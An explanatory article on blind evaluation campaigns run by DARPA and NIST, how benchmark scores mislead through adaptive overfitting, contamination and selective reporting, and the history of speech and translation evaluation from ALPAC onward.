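# Shared held-out evaluation campaigns and overfitting to public test sets

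## What a held-out test measures, and five reasons a score can mislead

A held-out test set is a collection of questions with known answers that developers keep from a machine-learning system while they build it and use only to measure the finished system. From the late 1980s, speech and language researchers in the United States organised their work around such tests. A neutral body, usually the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), withheld the questions until the test, every research group ran its system on them once, and the same body scored the results. Later the field came to rely on permanent test sets that anyone could download. Scores on these are harder to interpret because a system can do well for reasons that have little to do with how it will perform on new questions.

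### Training, development and test data

A machine-learning system gets its behaviour from examples. A program that tells cats from dogs in photographs adjusts its internal numbers until its answers match the labels in a training set. It could get a perfect score on that set by storing every photograph with its label, but that score would not show whether it could label a new photograph.

A model can score misleadingly well on its training data without memorizing it. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh, *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models*, compare predicting a quantity with a sloping line and with a constant. The constant can never beat the line on the training data, even if the data are random noise, because a line with zero slope is a constant and any other slope can fit some of the noise. A more flexible model therefore tends to look better on its training data,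 whether or not it has found a real pattern. Researchers want to know the generalization error, which the notes define as the expected loss (the penalty for a wrong answer) on a random future example. They don't have future examples, so they estimate this error from examples they held out.

Developers also make choices that training does not settle, such as how large to make the model or how to word its instructions. They compare the options on a development set, which is another batch of data with known answers. The winning option probably won partly by luck, so its development score overstates how good it is. In principle, developers use the test set only once, after they have made their last choice. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, recounts that machine-learning researchers put test sets on the internet, although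 statisticians prescribed keeping them locked away.

A test set that a whole field adopts becomes part of a benchmark. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define a benchmark as a dataset together with a metric, which a community of researchers adopts as a shared framework for comparing methods. The metric summarizes a system's performance as a single number. A leaderboard ranks systems by that number, and the top system is called the "state of the art". With most public benchmarks, developers run the test themselves, as often as they like.

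An evaluation campaign is a periodic event in which many groups run their systems on the same unseen data under common rules, and a neutral body scores the results. Organizations still run such campaigns. In July 2026, NIST launched its Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation, in which developers volunteer their models for testing on blind data in a closed environment, with common metrics and scoring (NIST, 2026).

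### Word error rate

For many tests the metric is accuracy, the share of questions a system gets right. Speech recognition needs something else, because a transcript can go wrong by having too many words or too few. The standard measure compares the system's transcript with a human one, the reference, and counts the smallest number of edits that separates them:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the reference

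If a speaker says "please send the report to the main office" and a system writes "please do send the report to main offices", the system has inserted "do", dropped the second "the" and replaced "office" with "offices". Those three errors against eight reference words give a word error rate of 37.5%. Lower is better, and the rate can exceed 100% because insertions count. If the speaker says "yes" and the system writes "yes I think so", it has made three errors on a one-word reference. Scorers also have to agree beforehand on details such as whether "$100" matches "one hundred dollars", or they will count differences in spelling as recognition errors.

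### Sampling error

Even a perfectly clean test gives an uncertain answer, because it contains only some of the questions it might have contained. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. If a system answers a proportion p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score, roughly the typical distance between the score and the system's accuracy over the whole population, is

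√(p(1 − p) / n)

For a score of 80% on 1,000 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 77.5% to 82.5%. The programming test HumanEval has 164 questions, so the standard error at the same score is 3.1 points. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

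The formula often gives too small a standard error. Reading tests ask many questions about one passage, and a system that misreads the passage will miss several together. When Miller corrected for this on DROP, a test of that type, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34. The error in the difference between two systems' scores is smaller when both answer the same questions, because both tend to miss the hard ones and some of the chance variation cancels.

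A score can also be used to estimate different things. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy. People who quote a benchmark score usually mean generalized accuracy, and the standard error above applies to that quantity. That standard error also assumes that the system was developed independently of the questions, which is harder to justify when the test set is public.

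### One exam, five explanations

Suppose a university department publishes an exam of 1,000 multiple-choice chemistry questions with answers, and a language model scores 80% on it. The model then scores 72% on 1,000 new chemistry questions. The two scores have standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4 points, so the standard error of their difference is √(1.3² + 1.4²), or about 1.9 points. The eight-point drop is more than four times that, so chance in the selection of questions is a poor explanation. Five other explanations are possible, and more than one may be true.

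The developers may have built 300 versions of the model over a year, checking each against the exam and keeping whatever changes raised the score. They never trained a version on an exam question. But some changes only happened to help with these particular thousand questions, and the developers kept those along with the real improvements. This is adaptive overfitting, in which part of a later system's score comes from choices guided by earlier scores on the same test.

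Contamination is more direct. The exam was on the web when the developers gathered their training text, and the model memorized some of the answers. It doesn't need to memorize many to raise its score. If it memorized 286 of the thousand answers and gets 72% of the other 714 right by its own ability, it scores about 800. A model that can look up the exam while taking it has the same advantage.

A model may also score 80% on a multiple-choice chemistry exam partly because its developers trained it on 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other sources. None came from the exam, but the model became very good at picking among four options, which is a different skill from doing chemistry. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this training on the test task in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, and do not regard it as malpractice. A second multiple-choice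 exam would not expose it, because the model would score 80% again. The score would drop to 72% only if the new questions required something different, such as a written answer.

Selective reporting can raise a published score without any change to the model. Developers run twenty variants, or one model under twenty different instructions, and publish the best result. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the principle with a cartoon about jelly beans: anyone who tests enough colours for a link with acne will find one that passes the usual threshold of statistical significance. If all twenty variants had a true accuracy of 80% and their chance errors were independent, the best would on average score about 2.4 points too high on a 1,000-question exam and about 7.5 points too high on a 100-question one. Variants of one model share much of their chance error, which reduces both figures.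 In a simulation on the blog levon003 (2025), the best of 24 settings, tested on 100 items, overstated its true accuracy by 1.5 points on average over 600 repetitions. Picking the best of several equally accurate variants would be unlikely to produce the eight-point gap on the chemistry exam, but developers could easily produce it by reporting the best of several variants that really differ in accuracy and then releasing a weaker one.

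The last possibility is distribution shift, meaning that the new questions are harder or cover other parts of chemistry. In that case, the 80% was a valid measure of performance on the original kind of question.

### Telling the causes apart

The most useful check is a reserve of unpublished questions. If the department had written 2,000 questions, shuffled them, published half and locked away the rest, the reserve would match the exam in difficulty and format, apart from sampling error. If a model also scored 80% on the reserve, that would rule out overfitting to the published half, memorising it and a lucky pick, leaving distribution shift or training on the test task to explain the 72% elsewhere. If it scored 72% on the reserve, one or more of the first three causes would have inflated its score on the published half.

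Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) found something close to this arrangement in over one hundred competitions on the Kaggle platform. Entrants checked their progress repeatedly against one held-out set, and a separate set, used only once, decided the final ranking. Most benchmarks have no such second set, so investigators have to look for other signs of overfitting.

Contamination raises the score on the particular questions that leaked. In the chemistry example, the model would get all of the 286 leaked questions right and 72% of the rest, whereas adaptive overfitting would produce no such split. To see the split, evaluators have to search the training data to find out which questions leaked. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a fairly thorough search, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for identical passages, near-duplicates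 and similarity of meaning. Simpler searches miss a lot. *BAITBENCH* (2026) cites work in which string matching failed to catch paraphrased test items, so a clean result from string matching alone is weak evidence that nothing leaked. No search of the training data would detect adaptive overfitting, because in that case the information about the test comes through the scores.

Adaptive overfitting is closely related to selective reporting, and telling them apart requires the developers' own records. In selective reporting, developers pick the best variant once, whereas in adaptive overfitting they pick repeatedly, starting each round from the last winner. If the developers fixed their twenty variants before seeing any score, the average of all twenty should be about the same on the exam and the reserve, and only the published winner should score lower on the reserve. After a year of adaptive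 choices, the recent versions would all have inflated exam scores, which would keep climbing while reserve scores flattened out.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked for the effect of training on the test task by giving every model the same practice before the test. Among 56 language models, they compared those from before November 2023 with later ones that had used the same amount of computation in their main training. The newer models led by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After the researchers briefly trained all 56 on the same task-relevant material, both leads shrank to about half a point, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

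That alone does not rule out memorised answers, but a further experiment makes them an unlikely explanation. On two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead in the usual format, where the tester checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, they found a lead about as large as the one on MMLU. Memorised answers would have helped in both formats, while practice at multiple choice helps only in the second.

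Distribution shift should lower the scores of systems that had no chance to adapt to the old exam, including perhaps those of chemistry students. It is also the explanation people most easily forget, since "the model did worse on new questions" sounds like a definition of overfitting. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between an old and a new score into three parts. With accuracies in place of their error rates, it reads:

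old score − new score = (old score − true accuracy on the old kind of question) + (true accuracy on the old kind − true accuracy on the new kind) + (true accuracy on the new kind − new score)

Adaptation to the test increases the first bracket, distribution shift accounts for the second, and the third is sampling error on the new test. The eight-point drop on the chemistry exam gives only the sum of the three, not the size of each, so a single model's drop does not prove overfitting.

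The second bracket can be large even when researchers are careful. Recht and colleagues built three new test sets for ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems name the object in a photograph. They drew all three from the same pool of images and removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand. The sets differed in how often crowd workers had picked each image as an example of its category. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 2 points higher on the set of most often picked images, 3 points lower on the middle set, and 12 points lower on the set whose selection rates were closest to the original's. A team that built only one of these sets could therefore have reported a slight improvement or a large drop, depending on which one it built.

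Testing many models of different ages helps distinguish adaptive overfitting from distribution shift. Developers of later models have had more opportunity to adapt them to an old test, so if adaptive overfitting were the main cause of lower scores on the new test, later models should improve on earlier ones by less on the new test than on the old. In the ImageNet data, each additional point on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one, which is why Recht and colleagues favour distribution shift as the explanation. They concede that this comparison would not reveal overfitting that affected every model's score by about the same number of points. Detecting that would require a new test set drawn from exactly the same distribution as the old one, and they knew of none for ImageNet.

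## How the campaigns began, what they achieved and what was said against them

The blind tests of the late 1980s were a response to a complaint, by then twenty years old, that researchers in machine translation and speech recognition had spent a good deal of government money and outsiders could not reliably tell what they had achieved with it. John R. Pierce, an engineer and vice president at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, made this complaint first about translation and then about speech.

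### The ALPAC report

By 1964 the US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the Central Intelligence Agency had been paying for research on automatic translation for about a decade. That April their joint working group set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, chaired by Pierce. Its report, ALPAC (1966), came out two and a half years later.

Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, describes how the committee chose to judge the research as a practical way of getting Russian documents into English rather than as science. The case for machine translation was weak on those terms because there was no shortage of human translators. One government service had about 4,000 under contract and used 300 in an average month.

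The committee noted that the government had no reliable way to measure translation quality, and one of the committee's members, the psychologist John Carroll, set up an experiment to measure it. The committee also drew on a 1965 study by the American Institutes for Research, which tested how well people read the same Russian documents in machine and human translations. In physics, readers of the raw machine output were 21% slower and 10% less accurate than readers of the human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. When a person had corrected the output first, the comprehension gap shrank to 13%, but correction took time. The Air Force's machine translation service needed 109 days for an average document, while outside contractors usually needed 65 days plus 1.3 days per thousand words.

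ALPAC also printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. Where the article mentioned guinea pigs, one system wrote "the maritime piglets" and another "sea SVINKI", leaving half the name in Russian. The committee compared these samples with twelve sentences from a 1954 demonstration by Georgetown University and IBM, and found the older sentences more readable.

Hutchins thinks this comparison may have been a major flaw in the committee's method. The makers of the 1954 program had built it to handle a restricted set of sentences, whereas the later systems were given text that nobody had prepared for them, and two of the four were still prototypes. The comparison was unfair to the later systems, but it also suggests why sponsors had come to expect so much. The 1954 demonstration was in effect a test on training data, so its good results did not show how well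 a system would handle new text.

The committee put government spending on machine translation and related subjects at $20 million over ten years. Hutchins estimates from the report's appendix and other evidence that $12–13 million is more accurate for translation research in the United States. He says the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years, though people can exaggerate its effect. Wayne State University continued its project until 1972 and the University of Texas until 1975, and several other projects had stopped before the report appeared. The first item on the committee's list of work that deserved support was practical methods for evaluating translations.

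### Pierce on speech recognition

In 1969 Pierce turned to speech in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America* titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" He wrote in the abstract, reproduced in slides from IEEE (2021), that general-purpose recognition seemed far away and that special-purpose recognition was severely limited. He reasoned that listeners supply from memory much of what they think they hear. On a noisy train, a native speaker of English can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot, because the native speaker is constantly guessing. Pierce inferred that a machine for typing out general speech would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language.

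He was ruder about how his colleagues worked. He wrote that they built elaborate systems that did very little or failed in obscure ways, and that nobody learned anything definite from them. The work had been "an experience, not an experiment". Furui (2015) recounts in *Whither Speech Recognition?* that Bell Laboratories then stopped its speech recognition research for several years, until a visiting researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT restarted it.

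One reply to Pierce's point about guessing was to restrict speakers to one narrow subject. They can sensibly say only a limited number of things about it, and a program with built-in information about the subject can make some of the guesses that a native speaker makes. Two years after the letter, the Defense Department's advanced research agency, now called DARPA, funded systems of this kind.

### The Speech Understanding Research programme

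A study group set numerical goals for the programme in 1971. Within five years, a system should accept connected speech from many speakers, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a grammar suited to one limited task. It should get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time, and it could use about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech. According to EBSCO, the programme had a budget of $15 million and would start with a fairly large pool of teams, then keep only the four most promising after two years.

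Carnegie Mellon University produced the best results. Its Harpy system reached 91% sentence accuracy with five speakers and a 1,000-word vocabulary, and its Hearsay-II system correctly interpreted about 90% of its spoken input. In *Speech understanding systems* (1977), the programme's steering committee concluded that the teams had shown speech understanding to be feasible. DARPA nevertheless let its funding of such research lapse for about ten years. *A Pendulum Swung Too Far* (Church, 2011) includes the agency's frustration with the programme in its account of funding winters, but it takes this from Wikipedia, which is weak evidence of what officials thought at the time.

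The goals were open to interpretation. They called for many speakers, for example, but did not say whether five was enough. The grammar mattered even more, because it limits which words can come next, and choosing among thirty possible words is far easier than choosing among two hundred. Whoever wrote the grammar therefore decided much of the difficulty. DARPA had given all the teams a number to reach but no common test. They worked on different tasks with different grammars, so a lower score could mean a worse system or a harder task.

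### Charles Wayne's restart

Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, attributes the 1975–1986 gap in American funding for speech recognition and machine translation to Pierce's two attacks. The attacks cannot fully explain the gap in speech funding, since DARPA began a $15 million programme two years after Pierce's letter. Disappointment with that programme probably contributed.

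Liberman credits the restart to Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA. Under Wayne's plan, every team would work on the same well-defined task with the same data, and a neutral agency, NIST (called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988), would score the results. Liberman thinks no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time, because sponsors wanted protection against what Pierce had called glamour and deceit. The programme started with easy material, sentences read aloud on restricted subjects, and the vocabularies eventually grew from 1,000 words to 64,000.

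Liberman later called this arrangement the common task framework. DARPA had already set numerical targets in 1971, but Wayne added common data and an outside evaluator, so a harder task could no longer explain why one group scored lower than another.

Few people liked the idea of shared evaluations at first. Engineers who agreed with Pierce doubted that measurement would help a project they considered hopeless. Researchers complained that it was like first grade, with someone telling them exactly what to do and then testing them over and over. But sponsors could see progress from one test to the next and kept paying. Researchers who had objected to two official tests a year were soon scoring their own systems every hour, and some groups valued taking part enough to join without funding.

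The hourly scoring let researchers hill climb by keeping each small change that raised the score, which is also how adaptive overfitting arises. This risk was acceptable in the campaigns because the official scores came from fresh data that had not been used in the hourly tests.

The revival had causes other than testing. Wayne also worked to find government agencies that needed the research, and good scores alone might not have kept the funding coming. Data became easier to get, too. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, recall that data sets were scarce before the Linguistic Data Consortium opened in 1992 and its European counterpart in 1995. They count this scarcity, along with slow computers, among several obstacles that later disappeared.

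### Campaigns for text, search and translation

Other fields soon had their own campaigns. The Message Understanding Conferences (MUC), which the US Navy started in 1987, tested information extraction. Systems read reports, for example about terrorist attacks in Latin America, and filled in a form with the perpetrators, victims and place. In the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) tests, which began in 1990, people asked aloud for flights and the system had to find the right entries in a database.

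NIST launched the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992 to test search systems. Each group received the same large collection of documents and the same requests for information. It returned the documents its system ranked highest, and human assessors judged them. NIST later ran regular tests of machine translation and of speaker recognition, in which a system decides whether two recordings come from the same person.

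Machine translation research had by then recovered from the ALPAC report, partly through work at IBM, where a group trained a statistical system on the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French. DARPA resumed funding translation on Wayne's terms, with common data and NIST evaluating the systems.

Academic communities copied the format without needing defence agency funding. In 2000 the Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF) took over TREC's testing of search across European languages. The Conference on Computational Natural Language Learning (CoNLL) has run a shared task since 1999, often on grammatical analysis. SemEval began in 1998 as Senseval, which tested whether programs could tell a word's different senses apart. The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), now a conference, has compared translation systems since 2006.

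Many of the fields in which machine learning has done best, including speech recognition, translation and fingerprint matching, relied on common tests of this kind. Their success is weaker evidence for shared testing than it may seem, because organisers choose tasks for which they can collect data and agree on the right answers, and learning systems would probably have done well on such tasks anyway.

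### The error-rate record

The best-known evidence of progress is a chart on which NIST plotted word error rates from its speech tests. The version in *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* covers 1988 to 2003 and has a separate line for each kind of speech. For Resource Management, people read aloud sentences about naval ships, with a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. The Wall Street Journal tests used sentences from the newspaper, with vocabularies of 5,000 and then 20,000 words. Later tests included radio and television news, and Switchboard used telephone conversations between strangers.

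By the early 1990s the best systems got about 4% of the words wrong on Resource Management. By the middle of the decade they got about 7% wrong on newspaper sentences with a much larger vocabulary. On broadcast news the lowest error rate fell from about 27% in 1996 to 13.5% in 1998. The hardest test was Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations. Richard Lippmann's *Speech Recognition by Machines and Humans* (1997) gave error rates on it of 43% for machines and 4% for people. By 2004 the best systems had cut the error rate on conversational telephone speech to about 15%.

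Liberman's summary of such records is that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year until they approach a floor, which depends on the task and the quality of the data. As a formula:

error after t years = floor + (starting error − floor) × (1 − r)^t

Here r is the yearly rate of improvement. If r is 10% and the floor is close to zero, the error halves in about six and a half years. The error on conversational speech fell from 43% to 15% in about nine years, or roughly 11% a year. Most of this came from many small improvements, and Liberman remarks that a change of 1% could be a reason to open the champagne.

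No line in the chart follows a fixed test over the whole period. NIST used new recordings for each round, so part of any change from year to year is distribution shift. When systems got good at one kind of speech, the campaign moved on to a harder one. The chart also doesn't separate the effect of better methods from that of faster computers and larger training sets. Still, a fall from 43% to 15% is far too large to be explained by an easy batch of recordings.

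Speech researchers were less sure that they were making progress. Church and Liberman cite a comparison of two surveys, from 1997 and 2003, in which experts estimated when various applications of speech technology would arrive. Both times the experts thought it would take about another decade. A 2009 survey again found the applications no nearer, and this time the forecast was about right, since Apple released its spoken assistant Siri in 2011. The surveys and the chart can both be accurate, because a system that gets one word in five wrong is much better than one that gets two in five wrong, but is still not much use for dictating a letter.

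### What TREC was worth

In *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (2010), which NIST commissioned, the research institute RTI International estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners had spent on TREC brought researchers between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits. Groups that took part did not have to build their own test collections, for instance. RTI also credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search engines between 1999 and 2009.

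The first estimate is more reliable, because people who would otherwise have had to build a test collection have some idea of what it would have cost. But RTI relied on researchers' own accounts, and those who had taken part in TREC for years had reason to think well of it. The second estimate, which credits TREC with a third of the progress in web search over a decade, requires a guess about what the search companies would have done without it. They had strong commercial reasons to measure and improve their results anyway.

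### Test conditions and real use

In the mid-1990s the European Commission asked a study group how it should assess language technology. The group's main reservation about purely technical tests was that they did not involve users trying to get something done. The people recorded for Resource Management, for example, were only reading sentences aloud. The interim *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation* (Crouch, Gaizauskas and Netter, 1995) compares such tests to rating cars by top speed, which is a sensible measure for Formula 1 but a poor one for most motorists. The group saw little point in a technical score that has no bearing on how well a system serves its users, or that rises as the service gets worse.

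They also list ways in which two versions of the same task can differ, such as subject matter, accent, telephone line quality, and whether people are reading or speaking freely. Such differences can have a large effect on error rates. In the campaigns' own results from the mid-1990s, the best systems made about six times as many errors on telephone conversations as on newspaper sentences. Lippmann reported an error rate of 3.6% on Resource Management when the system had a grammar specifying which words could follow which, and 17% when it did not. A buyer who relied on the lower figure but used the recogniser without such a grammar would have got far more errors than expected.

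The organisers could answer that they kept moving towards realistic speech, and the sequence from read sentences to telephone conversations supports this. They could add that sponsors mostly needed to know which methods were better, and a test can rank methods correctly even if it understates their error rates. That holds only if the ranking stays the same in real use, which the test itself cannot establish. Tests with real users are the obvious remedy. The 1965 reading experiments came much closer to measuring usefulness than word error rate does, but they needed new readers for every comparison and could not have been repeated every hour. Crouch and colleagues wanted to keep technical tests and tie them to studies of users.

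### Shortcuts

A system can also do well by exploiting how the test was built. Church and Liberman give an example from WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. Researchers made a benchmark from it by removing some links at random and having systems predict them from the rest. Suppose the training data link "car" to "auto" and "auto" to "automobile". WordNet normally links every pair of words in a group of synonyms, so it almost certainly linked "car" to "automobile" too, and if that link is not in the training data, it is probably in the test set. A program can work this out without knowing what the words mean. Church and Liberman compare this to counting cards in bridge.

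Keeping the answers secret doesn't prevent this, because the program infers them from the public training data. None of the five explanations for a misleading score fits exactly. The closest is training on the test task, since the program has learned something about the test that is of no use elsewhere. The remedy is to build a different test, such as one that asks about words not yet in WordNet. Church and Liberman suggest something similar because it would also be more useful.

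### Convergence on one method

Researchers have objected most strongly that common tests make everyone work the same way. In their 1996 paper *Towards Increasing Speech Recognition Error Rates*, Hervé Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan argued that speech researchers had tuned the standard approach for so many years that almost any really new approach would do worse at first. The standard approach was nearly as good as it could get, but if researchers pursued only what lowered the error rate, they would drop ideas that could eventually do better before anyone had time to develop them.

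Levinson made a similar argument in *Speech recognition technology* in the mid-1990s. He was introducing two papers that argued that machines made only about ten times as many errors as people, and that steady small improvements would close the gap. He replied that the gap was much larger, and that closing it would take basic research and a revolution in thinking.

Computational linguistics did converge on statistical methods. Church and Liberman report that the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics had very few statistical papers in 1990 and very few non-statistical ones a decade later. They complain that the literature has since been turning into "a giant leaderboard", in which publication depends on numbers and hardly at all on insight. But the timing does not prove that the tests caused the shift to statistical methods, because computers were getting faster and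 large text collections were becoming available in the same decade, and both favoured those methods. If the methods were better, it was sensible for the field to switch to them.

The history of neural networks can support either side of the argument over whether shared tests hold back new methods. Bourlard and Morgan had been combining neural networks with the standard approach since before 1990, but for most of the next twenty years the standard approach did at least as well in the main tests. Then, around 2011, larger networks of the same general type cut the error rate on Switchboard by about a third, and within a few years researchers were claiming to have matched human transcribers on it. Anyone who agrees with Bourlard and his colleagues can say that the tests delayed a better method by two decades. It is at least as likely that the method needed faster hardware and more data. Church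 and Liberman report a suggestion from colleagues that the field was slow to accept neural networks because it had no way to check whether they were a good idea, and they think shared benchmarks have helped neural networks gain acceptance.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Bernard Koch and David Peterson (2024) extend the argument to the present, tracing the dominance of ever larger neural networks back to the American government's turn to measured tests in the late 1980s. In their account, benchmarks gave the field a clear signal of progress and let newcomers contribute quickly, but also discouraged researchers from exploring anything other than scale. A simpler explanation for that dominance is that larger networks kept working better. Koch and Peterson's account is more convincing about what happens to the alternatives, because a common test can show that a new method has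 overtaken the old one but doesn't help a sponsor choose which of the lower-scoring methods to fund in the meantime.

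## How a blind evaluation campaign is run

Most campaigns that followed Wayne's plan repeated much the same cycle about once a year. The evaluator publishes the rules, the groups build systems on shared data, and the evaluator then sends out new test material and scores the groups' output. The groups compare methods at a workshop, and the old test becomes practice material. The steps guard against different causes of misleading scores. The first DARPA benchmark test, in March 1987, still lacked several of these safeguards.

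*Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), now NIST. The two participants were Carnegie Mellon University and BBN, a research company in Massachusetts. The task was Resource Management, which used sentences about naval ships, read aloud.

### Rules and shared data

Pallett asked both groups to run the same 100 sentences twice, once with a grammar that limited which words could follow which and once without, and to change nothing else between the runs. He also specified how systems should write their output. "It's" became "IT+S", HONG-KONG counted as one word and BERING STRAIT as two, and the year 1987 counted as three words. A group that settled these conventions after seeing its own output could choose the ones that gave it the fewest errors, a small case of selective reporting.

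Later plans specified more in advance. NIST (2012) published the plan for that year's machine translation test five months ahead and named BLEU as the official measure. BLEU scores a translation by the word sequences it shares with human translations of the same text. NIST also planned to report other measures, but a group that happened to score well on one of them could not present that score as its official result.

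The evaluator also arranges common training data. Texas Instruments recorded the Resource Management sentences, and about half of the recordings were for training. Doddington's *CSR Corpus Development* describes the division that became standard in DARPA's speech work, with separate recordings for training, development tests and the formal evaluation. If all groups train on the same recordings, none can win just by having more recordings. In 2012 NIST offered a "constrained" condition for Arabic and Chinese, in which groups could build their main translation system only from listed data. It also offered an "unconstrained" condition, in which they could add any publicly available data.

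Even in the unconstrained condition, groups had to leave out everything created in the months from which NIST had taken the test texts. For Chinese, these were July 2007 and January to March 2011. In 2005, NIST barred anything created or posted after 1 December 2004, though groups could search the web for older material up to the week of the test. Other outlets copy, quote and translate news stories, so a ban on the test documents alone would not have kept their content out of the training data. The date rule protects against this contamination only if groups apply it honestly.

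### New test material

The designers of Resource Management planned to use 1,200 test sentences for each of two kinds of system. Speaker-dependent systems are trained on the voice they will later have to recognise, while speaker-independent systems must recognise unfamiliar voices. In January 1987, NBS, DARPA and the participating groups cut the number to 100 sentences for each kind, partly because of processing time. In a separate live test, the systems recognised only three to five sentences in half an hour. At that speed, 1,200 sentences would have taken 120 to 200 hours, and the groups had to process every sentence twice.

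For the speaker-independent test, NBS chose ten people, seven men and three women, and took ten sentences from each. It asked the research institute SRI whether any of the candidates had unusual voices, and included one who did. The speaker-dependent test had 25 sentences from each of four people. For the live test, three visitors went to both sites and read 30 sentences each, so nobody could have tuned a system to those recordings in advance.

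The texts of the test sentences were not held out. BBN had written about 2,800 sentences by filling in some 950 patterns. NBS drew the test sentences at random from 2,200 of these, and both groups had the whole list. Pallett notes that some of the grammars had been fitted to the list, including the test sentences. Those grammars were contaminated because they contained information about what the speakers would say. The run without a grammar was much less exposed to this problem, which is a good reason to prefer its results.

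In later campaigns, the text was new as well as the recordings. For example, NIST's 2003 translation test used news agency stories from January and February of that year. New material protects against contamination, because developers can't have trained on stories written after they collected their data. It also protects against adaptive overfitting, because they can't have spent a year choosing between systems by their scores on those stories.

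### A short window and one declared system

NBS sent out the test recordings in the last week of February 1987, and the groups reported their results in March. Pallett forbade them to adapt their systems to the test material or to improve their results by analysing it repeatedly. But he allowed them to reuse it to show the effects of different grammars, training strategies, statistical techniques and system architectures. These cover most of what a developer might want to change. He conceded that such extensive use "constitutes training on test material" and limited how useful the sentences would be afterwards.

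By 2012 NIST had closed most of this gap. It emailed the texts to participants at the start of a five-day window, required them to return their translations shortly before noon on the last day, and prohibited anyone from inspecting the texts in the meantime. Every group had to complete a rehearsal first, so that formatting problems would come up before the real test. If a group fixed anything beyond formatting after its first submission, NIST listed the group as a participant but left the repaired system's score out of the official results.

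The groups ran their systems on their own computers, so NIST could not see whether anyone had looked at the test data. A group that broke the rules could be excluded from later tests and lose its licensed data. The short test window also gave a dishonest group only a few days to exploit what it saw.

To deal with selective reporting, NIST required each group to name one primary system for each language and training condition before it knew any scores. A group could also enter up to three contrastive systems to show the effect of an important change, but NIST compared only the primary systems across groups. A group might still have picked its primary system because of a lucky result on development data, but that luck would not carry over to new test material, so it would not inflate the official score.

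### Scoring and disputes

In 1987 each group scored itself with its own software and sent the data to NBS after the meeting. Pallett asked for the percentage of words recognised correctly, but reporting the percentages of insertions, deletions and substitutions was optional. A system that adds many extra words can still get most of the reference words right, so the required percentage could be high despite a serious fault. Pallett reports in *National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST)* that NIST had written a common scoring program by early 1989. Groups could then no longer gain from differences in how they counted.

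The program has to decide which word in the system's output corresponds to which word in the reference. Fisher and Fiscus, in *Better Alignment Procedures for Speech Recognition Evaluation*, give a short example:

| Reference | the | best | of | times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | the | test | – | times |
| Error | – | substitution | deletion | – |

The program could also have paired "test" with "of" and marked "best" as deleted, for the same total of two errors. It searches for the alignment with the lowest total penalty, where each substitution adds 4 and each insertion or deletion adds 3. A substitution therefore adds less than the equivalent deletion plus insertion, which would add 6.

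These weights occasionally produce an error count above the minimum. For example, if the reference is "a b c d e" and the system writes "d e f g h", five substitutions have a total weight of 20. Deleting "a b c", matching "d e" and inserting "f g h" has a total weight of 18, so the program reports six errors instead of five.

Fisher and Fiscus wanted the program to pair words that sound alike, such as "best" and "test". They showed 13 speech experts 25 sentences that the old and new methods aligned differently, without saying which method had produced which alignment. The experts preferred the new method's alignment in 292 of 325 judgments. The new method mainly helps with diagnosis, because developers want to know which words the system actually confused.

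A scoring program cannot correct mistakes in the reference answers. In the ATIS tests, NIST circulated preliminary scores, let the groups challenge reference answers, and ruled on the challenges before publishing official results. Groups have little reason to report mistakes that helped them, so these corrections will tend to raise scores. A sentence can be translated well in many ways, so NIST collected four independent human translations of each text to reduce the penalty for wording a sentence differently from one translator.

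### Significance tests

The evaluator then has to work out which differences between systems could be due to chance. For speech, NIST used a matched-pairs test. It splits the recordings into segments, takes the difference between two systems' error counts on each one, and compares the average difference with its standard error:

z = average difference / (standard deviation of the differences / √number of segments)

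Suppose system A makes 15 fewer errors than system B over 100 sentences, an average difference of 0.15, and the standard deviation of the differences is 1. Then z is 0.15 / 0.1, or 1.5, which is below the usual threshold of 1.96. With the 1,200 sentences of the original 1987 plan, the same average difference would have given a z of about 5.2. The smaller test saved computing time but could miss real differences of this size. The calculation also assumes that sentences are independent, which is doubtful when ten of them come from the same speaker.

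IBM had the lowest error rate in the 1998 broadcast news test, but its lead over systems from Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI was not statistically significant.

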